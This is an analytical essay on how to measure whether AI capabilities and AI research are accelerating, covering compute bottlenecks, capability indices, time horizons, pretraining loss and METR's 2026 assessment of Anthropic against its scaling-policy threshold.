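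One reason to doubt a low ceiling is that the CES formula also caps the gains from adding compute to a fixed staff. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited compute could make that staff at most 4 times as productive, so someone applying the formula in 2010 would have expected little from more compute. Since then, the compute used in notable training runs has grown more than a billionfold, and few researchers think it stopped contributing after the first fourfold gain. A defender of the formula can answer that the number of researchers also grew, and that nobody has observed labor growing a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

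Direct estimates have not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted CES functions to data from leading AI companies. Labor and compute were good substitutes in the baseline estimate but complements in a second estimate, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments near the frontier along with the largest models.

The disagreement therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient. If a method halves the compute needed for a useful experiment, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips, which partly makes up for their shortage of compute. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the best model, better algorithms do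 not increase the number of experiments. Methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, make this requirement more likely, because a small test can miss most of their benefit.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a stronger dependence on compute, in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Slower growth in compute therefore slows capability gains from both compute and algorithms. This assumption rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone, so the model can show what follows if compute drives algorithmic progress but cannot establish that it does.

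Kaplan's article partly supports each side. According to 机器之心, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, as AI makes research more productive. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) all use so much of it. A company whose final training runs are small may therefore still need many chips for research.

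### How short a training run can be

Eth and Davidson list the length of training runs as a separate obstacle, since each new generation of models could take months to train. If every generation needed a three-month run before work on the next could start, a company could train only four generations a year, however fast its researchers worked.

Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can get shorter as algorithms improve. Shorter runs let a company learn more often, but they use up efficiency gains that could have made the model more capable. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, a company could cut a three-month run to about two weeks after a year and get an equally capable model. If it split the gain evenly between speed and capability, the run would take a little over five weeks, and the model would be as good as one trained with the old algorithms on 2.4 times the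 compute.

Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Anthropic's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability, still rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly equal pretraining losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. Most of these gains must have come after pretraining.

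Work after pretraining also has delays. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so if a task includes a day-long experiment, the model can't learn from it in less than a day. This wait could grow as companies train models on longer tasks, even while the rest of training gets faster. No public data show the current length of the shortest useful training cycle at a frontier company, so a forecaster who assumes very rapid model generations should state and justify a minimum cycle length.

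Companies may also add delays on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Kaplan supports a further pause after each new frontier model finishes training, to evaluate the model before using it for capabilities research. Faster engineering would not shorten a fixed pause, so each pause would take up a larger share of the time between generations as everything else sped up.

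## Measuring how fast capabilities are growing

To tell whether capabilities are growing faster, a forecaster needs a measure of what models can do that goes back far enough to show the earlier pace. Merged code, staff surveys and researcher uplift instead describe what goes into AI research. To measure capabilities, researchers mostly use composite benchmark scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and how well a model predicts text. These measures can give very different rates of progress for the same models.

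### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Scores stay near 0% while the test is too hard, then climb, then level off near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks together using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula for a single question:

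p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies much the same formula to whole benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both. The formula then predicts these scores:

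| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the gain on the easy benchmark shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3. Someone watching only that benchmark would think progress had almost stopped. A model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50% still gets a rating of 150, as long as enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to link the two.

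Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Old and new growth rates can still be compared, because moving the zero changes neither rate and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The rate increased by about 90%. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, adds internal benchmarks.

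### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model many tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

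Results on a few tasks can shift a model's estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes. It had made only six attempts at tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity puzzles, and failed them all.

Measured growth also depends on the success rate chosen. By the formula, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. If h doubles while β falls from 1 to 0.8, the 80% horizon grows by only 41%. Something like this may have happened. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's 2026 revision of its tasks, noticed that after OpenAI's o3 the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept climbing.

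METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the revision, the estimated doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. *METR Time Horizons* uses the midpoint of 3.5 months, which is half the original doubling time and means growth of about tenfold a year. Using METR's data from before the revision, Epoch AI found a much smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

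A horizon that doubles at a steady rate already accelerates when measured in hours. Suppose it starts at one hour and doubles every six months:

| Year | Horizon at the start | Doublings during the year | Hours gained during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 hours | 2 | 48 |

Progress of two doublings a year is constant on a log scale, but measured in hours it is four times as fast each year as the year before. If a model instead gained another 12 hours in the third year, progress would be steady in hours but would slow from two doublings a year to 0.8. Forecasters use the log scale because the history is nearly straight on it, so "twice as fast" should mean that the doubling time has halved.

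Time horizons also become very uncertain once a model can do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure even with the new tasks.

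### Pretraining loss

A language model first trains on a large body of text by predicting each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

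Laboratories rarely publish their models' log-perplexity. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released it for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a private sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a bent line to the data, in which log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

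The early part of that record shows that loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over roughly that period, the best ECI score rose from 126 to 154. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of text is small.

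Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. He expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. According to 机器之心's summary, he favors loss because it condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

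Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He cites the three Claude Sonnet models that improved by more than ten AECI points at the same loss, as well as OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

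Kaplan also objects that if a limit were set on loss, developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the end of the training schedule, because customers do not pay for low loss. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Neither problem affects forecasts based on figures that companies recorded before anyone proposed a limit, but both could make the measure unreliable later.

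The figures that 机器之心 gives from Anthropic's charts show how loosely loss and capability scores are connected:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
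| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's November 9 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although 机器之心 in one place calls it a September release. The unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. The decline in Anthropic's loss sped up much less than OpenAI's. From the first Claude model, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From there to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.024 a year, about a third faster. If the unreleased November model is used as the endpoint, the decline is about 75% faster, still far from OpenAI's factor of seven.

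The two companies' absolute losses are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, while the one that splits it into 160 has a loss per token of 0.75.

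### Detecting a change of slope

To test for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the ECI record:

y = m + n·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is n before the date t₀ and n + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. A bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalize extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC, which favors a bend by odds of about 6 to 1. Refitting the line to randomly resampled data gave speedups from 1.3 to 3.1.

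The line is based on only 17 models, those that set a record when they came out. Six of them came out before the bend, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though it says dropping those scores does not substantially change its conclusions.

The fitted date of the bend may also be too early. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A bent line can't include a jump, so it fits the higher points after the jump by steepening earlier, which probably explains why the bend comes before the reasoning models.

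The April report includes a stricter test, which measured how well eight curves predicted the six months after the data used to fit them. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, despite implying very different futures.

The three metrics that accelerated were ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. They all draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so they are not three independent confirmations. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, was the exception. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone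 undetected.

A combined record can also hide each company's own trend. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Each company took the lead after its own speedup, so the industry record mostly followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later. On this reading, each company sped up once, and no company is improving at four times the original pace.

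More frequent releases can look like faster progress, which is a particular problem when studying iteration speed. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year. If the company releases one model a year, the newest public model is on average six months old and so 6 points behind. Releasing every three months cuts the average gap to 1.5 points. The change in schedule therefore adds an extra 4.5 points to the public record, which looks like an acceleration over a short period. Epoch AI checks for this by drawing a line between successive records instead of treating each release as a sudden step.

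### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's AECI scores followed a nearly straight line until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic's estimate of how much growth sped up depends on where the bend in the line is placed. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Mythos Preview is the only model after the later bend, so its score alone determines the new slope.

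Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about one point above the old trend line. A dataset of only record-setting models would include Mythos Preview and omit Opus 4.7, although both are evidence of what Anthropic could build that month.

Between the releases of Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, AECI rose by 9.5 points, or roughly 23 points a year. That is faster than the old rate of 15.5 but well below the steeper estimate of 67.4. A forecaster who had extrapolated the steeper estimate in April would have expected almost three times as much progress over those five months.

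Anthropic's unreleased models seem to have improved faster still, gaining 10.5 points between August and November, or roughly 42 a year. However, three months is a very short period, and the dates are known only to the month. Either the public or the unreleased series could be a reasonable guide if used consistently. Adding the unreleased November model to the end of the public series would mix real progress with the delay before release, making growth since June look like 39 points a year instead of 23.

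### Measures that do not use benchmarks

High benchmark scores do not guarantee useful work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Similarly, in METR's November tests, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show how far models still have to go, but measuring how fast they are improving would require repeating the same tests over time.

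*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours, since models with similar scores can have very different horizons. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 0.24 points apart, but their 50% horizons are 39 minutes and 122 minutes.

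Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries in several fields and checked whether the pace had changed. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical discoveries had sped up somewhat, though these are harder to count objectively. The pace of finding faster or more efficient algorithms had not changed dramatically.

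Discovery counts measure real results, but they also depend on how many people are looking. If twice as many security researchers start using the same model, they may find more vulnerabilities even if the model hasn't improved. The finding on optimizations is most relevant to AI research, where better methods are a large part of progress. It covers only public discoveries up to August 2026, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their best training methods secret.

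The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a more detailed history of one kind of optimization. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips in the least time, so writing more code helps only if it makes training faster. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, set by 36 contributors. Training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year.

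The contest offers some support for Anthropic's argument that most progress comes from small improvements. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, multiplied speed by about 21. Deeper ideas multiplied it by about another 1.5. But many of the easy gains relied on difficult research done elsewhere. One contestant gained 30% largely by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool that had taken other people much more effort to build. Techniques imported from papers and libraries multiplied speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by only 1.6.

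Progress on this task may not carry over to frontier models, which are at least hundreds of times larger. Even for small models, the rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. Two analyses of progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. One found a total speedup of 707-fold on fixed hardware, while the other found that the total cost fell about 75-fold.

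AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records, all since late 2025. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but said the same would be true of many recent human ones. It does not know how many failed attempts the agents made, how much computing power they used or how closely people guided them. METR also did not test whether records began to fall faster once agents joined, so the contest does not yet show whether AI has sped up this kind of research.

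## Finding the cause of an acceleration, with Anthropic in 2026 as the case

Anthropic's AECI scores have risen faster since late 2025, but whether the new pace lasts depends on its cause. If AI is doing more of the research, each better model could speed up work on the next. The gains from a wave of hiring or a new training method usually fade. If the company had been improving more slowly than usual before, its current pace may be normal.

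### How the explanations differ

More compute explains an acceleration only if compute started growing faster, because steady growth is already part of the baseline. Suppose algorithms supply two thirds of progress and training compute normally grows 4.3-fold a year, as it has for notable models since 2010. To double the pace of progress through compute alone, a company would have to increase its training compute about 340-fold a year (4.3 to the fourth power), which would be hard to miss in its records.

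A single large model can still cause a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's high score, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If extra compute produced the jump, progress could slow again in later models as compute returns to its trend. Distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a one-off jump requires results from those later models.

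Faster hiring would show up in headcount. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling overall progress through labor alone takes a labor uplift of about 5.3x. A company would therefore need more than five times as many researchers as it would have had on its old hiring trend, and probably far more, because output usually grows more slowly than headcount.

A new training method brings fast gains while a company scales it up and slower ones afterwards. *METR Time Horizons* predicts this pattern for reinforcement learning, with a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget, making it ten times larger raises the total cost by 9%, but the next tenfold increase raises the new total by 83%. After that, spending on it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. Other developers should also speed up when they adopt the method.

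A slow baseline makes the later pace look faster. A model series that gains 30 points a year is improving 1.9 times as fast as a baseline of 15.5 points a year, but only 1.5 times as fast as a baseline of 20. A forecaster can check for this by trying other starting dates or comparing the company with its rivals over the same months.

If AI caused the acceleration, progress should speed up as researchers rely on AI more. Anthropic's merged code gives a rough test. In the last quarter of 2025, merged code per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level. Kwa's simple formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6, which Greenblatt's rule converts to overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. In the second quarter of 2026, code per contributor was eight times its earlier level, which implies overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. So AI's effect in late 2025 was probably too small to explain a near-doubling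 by itself, but it was growing.

Even with perfect data, the share of an acceleration that comes from AI can depend on how someone calculates it. Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast, new staff make it 1.2 times as fast, and the two effects multiply to 1.8. If AI is added first, it accounts for 0.5 of the extra 0.8, or 63%. Removing AI from the combined total lowers the pace from 1.8 to 1.2, which is 0.6 of the 0.8, or 75%. Both calculations are valid, but only the second credits AI with the extra 0.1 that comes from the two causes reinforcing each other.

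### What METR examined

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

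The internal data covered most of the explanations above. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds employee surveys to this list.

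METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls these dates one of the most useful parts of the assessment because they put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

### The benchmark estimate

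In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

One of these choices is how to model the spread of difficulty among tasks, which matters more as models approach the top of a benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 in the earlier formula, a rise from 50% to 52% implies a gain of 0.8 points in ability, while a rise from 95% to 97% implies a gain of 5.3, or about four months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. Near the top, a few lucky answers or wrongly marked questions can therefore shift the estimate a lot. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.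 Saturation can also lead to underestimates of progress, because flawed questions can keep a better model from scoring higher.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The analysis of the Mythos Preview jump raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its recent scores compared with independent tests. If so, part of the 1.9 reflects a better fit to the tests. Anthropic may have found the same benchmarks easier to optimize for in 2026 than in 2024, but no public evidence shows this.

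The unreleased models are the best evidence against a one-off jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. (A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a model.)

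Outsiders can now make their own rough check because Anthropic published scores for some unreleased models in December. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025. At the old pace of 15.5 points a year, Anthropic would have reached about 151 by October 2025. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 thirteen months after that October, so growth from the projected score was 26 points a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. Using the unreleased November model instead gives 2.1 times, which is too high because it mixes the internal and public series. Both results support a substantial acceleration, although both depend on METR's baseline and Anthropic's choice of tests.

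Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is their judgment, not a statistical interval like the one around 1.9. The judgment is based on more than AECI, but it applies only to well-specified tasks, with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR says the connection to broader abilities is uncertain. A model could become much better at running a defined experiment without becoming better at choosing one.

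### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If "twice as fast" means an extra 100%, AI contributes 80 percentage points, which alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Splitting the acceleration on a log scale instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast overall, AI's 80% share would make it about 1.24 times as fast.

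METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. To rule it out, METR had to compare how fast compute was growing before and after October 2025, which it could do with Anthropic's internal records. As the 340-fold example shows, even rough records would be enough to reject training compute as the explanation for the whole doubling, but ruling out a small contribution would require better ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs were also modest in size, which is further evidence that faster compute growth was not the cause.

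The causes of the acceleration may have changed over the year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the faster pace now. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view, but the view is consistent with the record of merged code, which showed a much smaller effect from AI in late 2025 than by mid-2026. It is also plausible given diminishing returns, because some input must have kept growing to sustain the faster pace, and AI models improved throughout the period.

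The interviews suggest that AI contributed to the speedup, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on its share. Brinsa reports one researcher as saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

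Staff estimates of their own speed add little evidence. The twelvefold figure that Cotra cites came from Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Slack shows reactions to everyone in the channel, so early votes could have influenced later ones. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true twelvefold uplift would at first make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, which is near the top of METR's range.

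METR's conclusion about training runs does not establish how much compute for experiments contributed. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic expanded this compute in proportion to its researchers' output. Under Greenblatt's rule, the value of an extra chip for research depends on how much research labor there is per chip. If AI triples the effective labor, an extra chip becomes more valuable, so a company facing a constant chip price should keep buying until it has three times as many. AI then accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

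This argument fails if Anthropic could not get the chips or had to pay steeply rising prices for them. It also fails if Anthropic had to take chips from customers or training runs, because each additional chip would mean giving up more valuable work. If the company tripled its effective labor but only doubled its experiment compute, AI's share of the split would rise from 55% to 66%, which is 53% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli's calculation therefore requires records of how Anthropic allocated its chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the plan midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

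Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the gains from both the faster researchers and the extra chips. But a forecaster needs to separate the two, because future models might keep raising researchers' output while the supply of chips runs short. Tadepalli also concludes that the distinction favors rules restricting compute for research.

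AI's share of the acceleration is smaller in estimates based on researchers' output than in METR's estimate. The uplifts inferred from merged code would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. If the total acceleration is twofold, AI would account for about 20% to 60% of it. However, the code figures end in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's staff had better models by October. Some of the difference could come from that improvement, and the rest from extra compute, hiring, errors in the uplift estimates or a slow baseline. Until Anthropic publishes more, AI's share could reasonably be anywhere from under half to METR's 80%.

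### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lays out how the company manages severe risks, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

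METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated research. Anthropic judged in its risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but largely because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

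METR recommended that Anthropic publish earlier signs of progress. The February report already relied on some that Anthropic had not published. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this evidence included internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

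The private version was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

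Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate, 1.97, was to the threshold of 2. The difference is about 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

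In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Her conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, because METR finds that progress has doubled in pace and attributes most of the increase to AI. The policy, as she describes it, does not require AI to account for the whole doubling. If it did, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast.

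The sources compare Anthropic's progress with different baselines. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was slow for Anthropic, progress at twice its rate might still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate. AI may also have helped somewhat by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too fast and the measured acceleration too small. Benzinga describes a comparison with how fast Anthropic's research would go today without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress could be twice as fast as it would be without AI but less than twice as fast as in 2024.

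### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because researchers could compare how much faster methods had improved with the growth in staff and experiment compute. METR also published no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether pretraining or reinforcement learning sped up more.

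METR reports that Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning for the redactions and wrote that they forced readers to depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

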